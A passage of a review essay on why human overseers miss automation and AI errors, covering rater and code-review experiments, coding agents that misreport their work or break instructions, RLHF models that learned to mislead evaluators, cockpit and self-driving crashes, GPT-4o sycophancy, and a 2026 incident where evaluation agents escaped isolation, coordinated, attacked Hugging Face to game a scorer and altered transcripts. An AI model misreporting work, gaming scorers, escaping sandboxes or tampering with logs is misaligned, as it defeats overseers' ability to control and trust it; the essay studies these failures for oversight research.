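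Some raters worked alone. A second group saw up to three possible answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without the model's own ranking. For a third group, the model Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in its own answers wherever it was confident. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters for each question.

| Kind of help | Overall accuracy, alone and with help | Accuracy where the model was wrong, alone and with help | Change where the model was right |
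|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers (Sonnet) | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and wrong on 34.7%, so the net change for the first kind of help was

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

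This trade-off is bad for oversight because a company that already has the model's answers gains little from raters who agree with the right ones. It needs raters to catch the wrong ones, and raters who had help caught them much less often. On detailed plans that were unsafe, for instance, raters working alone were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for those with the two kinds of help.

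Simple deference does not explain this well, because raters who saw several possible answers did not know which one Sonnet had ranked first. Yet when Sonnet's first-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the dataset about deception and 16% of the time on a dataset about which of two replies a user had preferred. Perhaps the model gave better reasons for its first-ranked answer, or perhaps people tend to make the same mistakes as models. Neither explanation requires raters to believe that the model is usually right.

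Shi and colleagues say their comparison does not establish that the help caused the difference. They ran each condition as a separate study and have no record that people were assigned to conditions at random. On the dataset of agents' plans, only 11 people worked alone, compared with 21 and 43 in the other two groups, so a few unusually good raters could have affected the result.

The researchers also classified each question by whether the model had answered it correctly in a separate test, regardless of the help the rater received. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web in that test but not when it was helping raters. Some raters must therefore have received bad help on questions classified as correct, and some may have received good help on questions classified as incorrect. Finally, the researchers chose datasets on which AI models still made many mistakes, so the results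 are weak evidence of how people would do with a model that is nearly always right.

### The same mistake from an AI or a colleague

People might accept wrong advice because of what they believe about machines, or because they tend to accept advice from anyone. To find out which, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had graded it and others that an AI had.

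The exercise had five answers, and the teachers had a list showing which were correct. In one version four were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. In the other version one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggested 5 was too lenient. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points off.

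When the grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the harsh grade came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate the gap between the two groups at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

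When the AI's grade was too harsh, teachers removed only about half of the error, even though they had the information they needed. Neither lack of skill nor difficulty in finding the answer can explain that. But most of the effect wasn't specific to AI, since a colleague's wrong grade influenced them nearly as much. Sánchez describes a similar result for physicians, whose diagnoses suffered about equally from the same wrong advice whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert.

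This result counts against the perfect automation schema. If teachers had believed that the AI nearly always worked, they should have given its grade more weight in both versions, but they did so only in the harsh version.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent. In their analysis, beliefs about the grader's ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own grades, so the ratings may partly be justifications for those grades. The experiment shows that a label can change how people respond to a mistake, but it doesn't show that teachers expected the AI to be right.

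### What would show a correctness assumption

People in these experiments could follow wrong advice without expecting it to be right, and could have said beforehand that the system might well be wrong. A student in the flight simulator may have been watching the target instead of the gauges. A nurse may have treated a risk estimate as one more piece of evidence, and a rater may have found a bad argument convincing.

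Researchers could test for the correctness assumption directly by adding a simulation test to each case, in which participants predict the AI's advice before seeing it. Schlicker and colleagues came fairly close. They collected first answers from half of their participants and asked about trust after every fifth heart sound recording, but they did not ask participants to predict the AI's answer for each recording.

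Such predictions would make disagreements much more informative. Suppose a physician is fairly sure she hears a murmur and predicts that the AI will call the recording abnormal, but the AI calls it normal. If she makes the correctness assumption, she will keep deciding that she misheard, even after many such disagreements.

Varying what people are told about the system's accuracy would also help. One group could hear that the AI is right 96% of the time, another that it is right 70% of the time, and a third could hear nothing. If people rely on evidence, the first two groups should treat the same advice very differently at first and more alike as they gain experience. The third group matters most, because if its members defer to the AI as much as the 96% group does, they must have assumed high accuracy without being told.

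Researchers would also need to let participants check the advice in a way that takes a little time or effort, such as waiting a few seconds to see a second test result. A participant who predicts that the AI will be wrong and still does not check is not assuming that it is correct. She may be in a hurry, or may not think the case is worth the trouble. A participant's behaviour would clearly suggest that she assumes the AI is correct only if she kept skipping checks after errors had become common enough to justify them, and still predicted each time that the AI would give the right answer.

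## Studies of people reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent may search websites, edit files and run commands for many steps before anyone checks its work. Reviewing that work is harder than judging a single piece of advice, such as a suggested rating for a mammogram. The record of the agent's steps may be too long to read in full, and because the reviewer didn't take those steps, they don't know where things could have gone wrong. The agent also hands over a finished result, which can look like what the user asked for even when it isn't. For example, a program can run and still compute the wrong thing.

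In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm work with a web-browsing agent. One task was to find how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed this, although the cart contained two.

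In a second study, 12 people judged tasks the agent had already finished. Those who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". This resembles a prediction from Dennett's design stance, because the reviewer works out what the plan should produce and assumes that each step worked. But a sensible plan can still fail at one step, as when the agent opened the right recipe page but did not scroll down to the recipes.

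Software developers often rely on tests instead of reading the agent's steps. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large company. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, so some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. How safe this is depends on what the tests cover.

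### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when an agent's code passes its tests but is still wrong. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some knew at the time that they were checking too little, while others realised it only after something went wrong, such as the AI citing an article that did not exist.

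The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two others its code passed the automatic checks but had a silent defect, and in the last two its code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could hand in a task, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

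Participants readily identified the visible failures, but this is weak evidence of vigilance because the comment pointed out the problem and they could not submit the task until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Defects fixed | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge class times that overlap | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
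| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their later classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Give each machine's latest status | Kept the first reading listed | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list by time of request | Kept a person's first-listed request, even if another was earlier | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capital letters | Separated them again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
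| Total each member's charges and refunds | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants' confidence that their final code met every requirement hardly varied, although some defects were far harder to find than others. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Some of this confidence is expected, because participants who doubted their code could keep working on it before submitting it. The ratings therefore show that participants thought they had checked enough, but not what they had expected of the agent beforehand.

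Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the defect. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye tracking nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the two outcomes.

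More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so using them regularly had apparently not taught people where to look for errors.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. In the last three, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but their checks more often exposed the defect, and they recognised it more often. This fits the reasonable-bet account, in which people change their expectations when they see evidence of hidden errors, though practice with the tasks could also have helped.

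A visible failure may have a similar but shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that one success is enough to make people relax.

### Why reviewers missed the defects

A reviewer can miss a defect because they assume the code does what it should, because they run a test that can't reveal the defect, or because they lack the skill to recognise or repair it. Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test inputs and edits to work out how far each got. The table gives their counts for the 43 unfixed defects and the explanation that seems to fit each group best.

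| What the participant did | Cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 | Assumed the code worked, or thought more checking was not worth the effort |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | Unclear |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | Wrong test |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 | Assumed the code worked, or did not know what the result should be |
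| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Lack of skill, or lack of time or effort |

In the billing task, a sensible test could miss the defect. A participant who entered a cancelled charge would have seen the right total, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To expose the defect, participants had to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Suppose a reviewer enters a $50 charge and a $50 refund, sees a total of $50, and moves on. If she knows that the total should be zero, she has probably seen what the code should do instead of what it did. The five cases in which participants misread such evidence are the experiment's closest match to the correctness assumption, but those participants may instead have misunderstood the task or barely glanced at the result. Asking participants to write down the expected result before each test would help to separate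 these possibilities, because a reviewer who wrote "0" and then accepted "50" would have known the right answer, while one who wrote "50" would have misunderstood how refunds should work.

Misreading the evidence was also fairly rare. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and recognised it in 30. If they had generally seen what they expected to see, they should have missed many more. If participants assumed the code was correct, this probably affected their reviews mostly at an earlier stage, when they were deciding what to test.

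The 23 cases with only general checks are therefore the most important and the hardest to interpret. Someone who asks the agent to "check" its own code may believe the code is right, be unable to think of a better test, or think the task isn't worth more effort. One participant said the tasks had felt low-stakes. Rerunning the supplied example is also a positive test, since the reviewer expects it to succeed. The benefit of programming skill doesn't show which explanation is right either, because skilled programmers are better both at thinking of tests and at understanding the results.

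Reviewers who read code instead of running it can also mistake what it should do for what it does. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. In one example, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. To avoid comparing a number with itself, the assertion skips pairs with equal values, when it should check whether their positions in the list are the same. If the list contains 5 twice, the assertion ignores that pair, even though the two numbers differ by zero. A programmer who knows the line's purpose could easily read "not the same value" as "not the same item".

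The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, with about the same confidence in both judgements. They therefore accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions. Someone who assumed that every assertion was correct would have accepted them all, and someone guessing would have accepted half of each kind. The programmers leaned towards acceptance, but they were also poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones.

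Ten other programmers described their reasoning aloud in a follow-up study. They often compared each part of an assertion with the function's written description, which may explain why they missed errors in code that resembled the description. They may have expected the code to be correct, or they may have used a quick method that works badly on this kind of error.

### What developers notice in real sessions

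Researchers can measure how many defects people miss in a laboratory study because they planted the defects themselves. Records of ordinary work show the divergences developers meet in practice, but only those that someone noticed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, recorded from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed nearly half of these candidates as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

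The table gives the share of episodes that involved each kind of divergence. The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes involved more than one kind.

| What the agent did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Marked tasks as done without the developer's required approval |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Added endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
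| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Reported all ten parts of a task complete when a feature did not work |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test with the wrong expected answer |
| Misdiagnosed a problem | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed a slide's layout when asked to explain it |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Used a command format that the developer's system did not accept |

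The most common kind is what happened to Summer Yue, whose agent deleted emails without her approval. An overseer who checks only whether the code works would miss many such cases, because working code can still break an instruction about how to write it.

The study counted a divergence only if the developer noticed it. Some developers noticed immediately. In one session, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a task was completely finished, and it replied that all ten parts were in place. In the next message, the developer reported an error caused by a missing database column. In another session, the developer objected only after the agent's changes to a login system had destroyed users' data. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in about 90% the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust.

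The agents seldom fixed problems without help. Only 1,504 episodes reached a visible resolution within the session. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 5.5% the developer took over. The agent corrected itself in only 3.0%. However, the method was likely to miss self-corrections because it looked for episodes in which developers had objected.

These figures don't measure how often developers wrongly assume that an agent has done what they asked. Developers who never notice a broken instruction, or who repair the code without comment, leave no objection in the record. The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Developers objected 0.132 times per message when they worked with an agent inside a code editor and 0.051 times when they used one from the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks. The command-line agents may have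 diverged less often, or the developers may have seen less of what they did.

The number of objections per message also fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while a growing share of the remaining objections concerned agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work. Either better agents or less careful developers could explain the overall fall. But a shift from faulty code towards misreporting would make oversight harder for anyone who relies on an agent's own account of its work.

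### Convincing answers and readable reasoning

Even reviewers who expect errors find some wrong work hard to reject. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. A wrong answer can get a high rating if it looks right.

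Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model based on ratings of similar answers and another based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for approval by evaluators who mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

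| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were hardly any more accurate after training. The reading model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

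The increase must have come from the answers themselves becoming more convincing. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so laziness does not explain it. They also did not know which version they were judging, so the cause was not a stronger assumption that the trained models were correct. An evaluator whose tests all pass may be reasoning sensibly from incomplete evidence.

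Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the passages, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

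Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full text. This time, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its rewards increased. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two versions of the training, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence of how often standard training produces misleading models, but they still show that careful people accept more wrong answers when those answers are better argued.

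Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers might read it to avoid being misled. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in that reasoning influenced later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. They then showed 80 university graduates the reasoning for simple maths problems and asked them to pick the cause of a marked sentence from four options.

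Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer over a question did not help, and neither did experience with AI. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of those questions. Participants scored 38% on reasoning by the model DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, worse than guessing, on reasoning by Qwen-3.

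One problem concerns a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that affected it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting an earlier sentence that repeats the distances from the problem made no difference. A reader who expects each step to follow from the facts it uses, as in a good argument, would wrongly choose the sentence that repeats the distances.

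However, after the researchers deleted the sentence with the distances, the model could still get the same facts from the original problem. The test therefore counts a sentence as irrelevant whenever the model can find its contents elsewhere, even if the model would normally have used that sentence. Some participants may have scored badly despite having a reasonable idea of what the model relied on. The experiment shows that people misjudge how a model reaches an answer, but because the models solved all of these problems correctly, it did not test whether reading the reasoning helps people notice a wrong answer.

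## Case reports from cockpits, cars and AI testing

After a real failure, investigators have to work backwards from the outcome, using recordings and interviews to establish what the overseers expected.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the plane's automation, which led him to switch off its speed control without meaning to.

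A 777's autopilot steers the plane and raises or lowers its nose, while its autothrottle moves the thrust levers. In its speed mode, the autothrottle adds power when the plane falls below the speed the pilots have chosen. In HOLD mode, it leaves the levers where they are, and the pilots have to control the power themselves.

*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes the approach in detail. The pilot flying was a trainee captain with 9,684 flight hours, only 33.5 of them in a 777. The experienced captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot watched from the seat behind. The radio signal that guides planes down at the right angle was out of service, so the trainee had to judge the descent himself, which he had never done in a 777 outside a simulator.

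About five nautical miles from the runway, the plane was 450 feet too high. To come down faster, the trainee selected the "flight level change" mode. But less than a minute earlier he had entered 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The plane was below that height, so the automation started a climb. The trainee reacted by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD. The cockpit display showed the change, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

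From then on nothing was controlling the plane's speed, and the engines stayed at idle until the last few seconds.

| Height | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 feet | 165 knots | The instructor said "speed", and the trainee set a target of 137 knots |
| 500 feet | 137 knots | The speed matched the target, but was falling fast |
| 219 feet | About 130 knots | Lights by the runway showed that the plane was too low; the instructor then said "It's low", and the trainee raised the nose |
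| 39 feet | 103 knots | The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instructor called for the crew to abandon the landing |

The trainee told investigators that he believed the autothrottle was "always working" and would keep the chosen speed even after he had moved the levers by hand. FlightGlobal reported that he was "astonished" when it did not. Nothing had broken, and the autothrottle worked as Boeing intended, though not as the trainee wanted. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the board, said the pilot had expected the plane to do something "that it wasn't designed to do". The trainee was taking the design stance, which means predicting what a system will do from what it is designed to do, but he was mistaken about the design.

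The trainee had some grounds for that idea. The autothrottle did control speed in other modes, and it could switch itself on if the plane became too slow, although not in HOLD. He had landed with radio guidance on all his earlier 777 flights with passengers, so he may never have encountered this exception. But he had probably heard about it. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that a ground instructor said he had warned a group of students about it, including the trainee. If so, the warning in class was not enough to change what the trainee expected in flight.

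The crew also had a lot to do. During the final descent, the instructor was running through a checklist, and the crew had to prompt air traffic control for permission to land. The trainee was watching the runway lights closely because he feared he would fail the training flight if all four turned red. It was also the middle of the night in Seoul. NTSB investigator William Bramble said the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed and the trainee at least 24. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, without ranking them.

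Inattention alone does not explain two of the trainee's responses. When the instructor said "speed", the trainee set a new target of 137 knots, which the plane would slow to and hold only if the autothrottle was working. Setting a target also marks it on the speed display, so he may have had both purposes in mind. When the instructor said "It's low", the trainee apparently took this to mean the plane's height and raised the nose, which slowed the plane further. Someone who thinks the speed is under control will naturally hear an ambiguous warning that way. A quick look at the speed display at 500 feet could also have misled him, since it would have shown exactly the speed he expected.

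The trainee gave his explanation after the crash, when he had reason to blame the automation. But investigators found similar misunderstandings among other Asiana pilots who were not involved in the crash, as well as gaps in Boeing's manuals and the airline's training.

Gaps in a manual had contributed to an earlier crash, when a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 came down near Amsterdam in 2009 after its left height sensor failed. The pilots were using the right autopilot, which has a separate sensor, but the autothrottle always took its height from the left one. Neither the training nor the manuals available to 737 pilots mentioned this, and Dekker (2023), in an analysis for the Dutch investigators, argues that they suggested using the right autopilot would protect against a fault on the left. Unlike the Asiana trainee, who had probably heard of the exception, these pilots could not have learned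 how the system worked from the information Boeing gave them, so it was reasonable, though wrong, for them to expect this protection.

### Pilots in simulators

Simulator studies can show whether such misunderstandings are common among pilots who have not crashed. In 1994 Nadine Sarter and David Woods published an experiment in which 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 through events that tested their knowledge of its flight automation. The pilots generally coped with routine tasks. They had trouble mostly in unusual situations with little time, where they lost track of which mode was active or did not know what it would do next. Some did not realise they had these gaps in their knowledge, because ordinary flights seldom exposed them.

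Regular use of a system can therefore leave a pilot with a mental model that works nearly all the time. At the meeting where he discussed flight 214, Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they didn't feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown with it for about three months. They estimated that 42% of what they knew about it came from flying rather than from the classroom. A pilot who learns that way will understand the common modes well and the rare ones badly, and may have no way of telling which modes they misunderstand.

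A pilot who misses a mode change may have had the wrong expectation or may not have looked. Mumaw (2000), in slides for a study of Boeing 747-400 pilots, asked whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan their instruments badly or because they have the wrong knowledge and expectations. Eye tracking can help answer this. In a study reported in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked where 20 experienced 747-400 pilots looked and tested their understanding of the system. Each pilot flew for an hour in a full simulator, with several difficult events involving the automation.

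The pilots watched basic information, such as speed and height, much more than the displays that showed what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. Dividing attention this way is sensible as long as the automation's mistakes soon show up in the speed or height. On flight 214 the crew missed the mode change, as pilots often did in the simulator, but they also failed to watch the speed, which would normally have alerted them to it.

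Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite the 2007 study as evidence that a pilot can look straight at an indication without understanding it. They add that a pilot can also be aware of something without having looked at it. Both the Asiana trainee and his instructor expected the autothrottle to maintain speed. If the trainee believed that it did so in HOLD mode, a longer look at the word HOLD would not have helped him. It might have helped his instructor, who did not know that the mode had changed.

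### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the operator had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact.

The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, not waiting to see what the car would do, so knowing its weaknesses would not have helped her. She could have braked without any knowledge of the software if she had seen a person ahead. A different operator could still have misjudged the car. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. An operator who wrongly believed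 that the car would recognise anybody on the road might have waited too long to brake.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Expectations may have affected whether the operator watched the road, since few people would look at a phone in a car they expected to crash. But an operator can know that a system sometimes fails and still not watch it, like the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

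On Asiana flight 214, the pilots were working hard on the landing, and their expectation affected which instruments they read and how one of them understood a warning. The Uber operator in Tempe was not working on the task at all. Preventing a repeat would therefore require different measures, teaching the Asiana pilots how the autothrottle worked and keeping the Uber operator's eyes on the road, even though both crashes are often described as cases of people trusting automation too much.

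### Testers who noticed something wrong

AI developers check a new model with automated tests, user trials and hands-on testing by experienced staff. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, and could also endorse their doubts, encourage their anger or urge them to act on impulse.

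OpenAI described how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. Automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it had not asked the testers to look for it, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

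The testers had the skill and attention to notice a problem, and they did not assume that the model was behaving as it should. The failure came when managers decided how much weight to give the testers' warnings. The managers did make a kind of correctness assumption, because they took good scores as evidence that the model was behaving well in ways the scores did not measure. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up has shown that they liked it, but may well have been misled by it. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on those button presses, and thought that this had weakened the training that kept sycophancy in check.

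It is harder to say what a careful manager who didn't know what would happen next should have done. Testers who try a model for a few hours often dislike something about its tone, and a company that delayed the release each time would seldom release anything. Whether the managers misjudged the warning depends on how often such comments had preceded real problems, which OpenAI did not publish.

### Agents that should have been working alone

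In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later examined the records with a colleague from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about the automated scorer, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks they could not solve.

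Staff had assumed that the agents could not reach each other or the internet. They had some basis for this, because OpenAI had tested the barriers around the agents before relying on them, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By July, however, the company also had evidence that the barriers did not work. METR did not examine how OpenAI had responded to that evidence, so what is known about the warning signs comes from OpenAI itself, partly through Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which describes the company's technical report.

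| Date in 2026 | Sign | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Did not make its importance clear to those who led the response in July |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using the message board to move through the network | Decided that the evaluation could continue |
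| 4 and 5 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an internal service to fail | Removed known weaknesses, rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Began an investigation and started to stop the evaluations |

Security staff opened their inquiry into the failed service on 5 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

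At OpenAI, the team in May and the on-call staff in June both saw agents doing what they should not have been able to do. The on-call staff judged that the divergence did not justify stopping the run, so their decision was more like the one about the sycophantic model. The leaders of the July response came closer to making the correctness assumption. They repaired a security problem in a piece of infrastructure, and the company then went back to treating the agents as isolated. But OpenAI says that these leaders did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents had been communicating, so their mistake may have come from not receiving the evidence rather than from ignoring it.

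OpenAI could have got the evidence from the AI monitors it already used to check the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after the attack, using what it had learned about the behaviour involved. Even so, the assumption of isolation probably mattered most in the decision to leave the monitors off, because someone who believes that agents can't get out has little reason to monitor them for escapes.

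Experience with the company's public products could also have misled people. OpenAI later tested how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during this kind of evaluation. When the model had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it was without them. Staff who mainly knew how the models behaved in ordinary use would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk, even if they were right about ordinary use. The company has not said whether anyone reasoned this way.

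Reading a few of the agents' records might not have revealed that they were using a message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 1,200 took part, 6% of the records would mention the board, and a reviewer who read ten at random would have had a 54% chance of finding no sign of it (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). A reviewer looking for trouble could have started with the records from 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents' use of the board grew out of tasks that were often impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198.

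METR also found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that in places a transcript showed a different action from the one the agent had taken. The alterations were small and easy to spot, and according to Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than human readers. But the experiments on reviewing agents' work all assumed that the log was accurate. A reviewer who doubts an agent's conclusions but trusts the log is still assuming that part of the system is working correctly.

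### What an investigator expected

METR's investigators knew before they began that something had gone badly wrong. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* nevertheless lists five things she had misjudged. She had thought that a few agents had escaped separately, not that 1,200 were cooperating. She had read reports that agents left notes for one another, but suspected that journalists had garbled a description of something ordinary. She had thought the agents were trying to get the answers to their tasks, but they had already worked out how to do that and were worried about how the scorer would judge their methods. She had also not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put so much work into altering their transcripts.

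Cotra expected the agents to misbehave, but in a smaller and more familiar way, so the correctness assumption can't explain her surprise. The AI researchers whose forecasts Betley's team collected were in a similar position. Cotra's first interpretation of the reports about notes does resemble Steven Schwartz's explanation for the cases he could not find, except that she then checked.

Her list is also a rare case of an overseer writing down what she had expected. But she wrote it after she knew the answers, and people easily misremember what they used to believe. Expectations recorded on the day she arrived at OpenAI would have been better evidence.

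### Reading a score when models cheat

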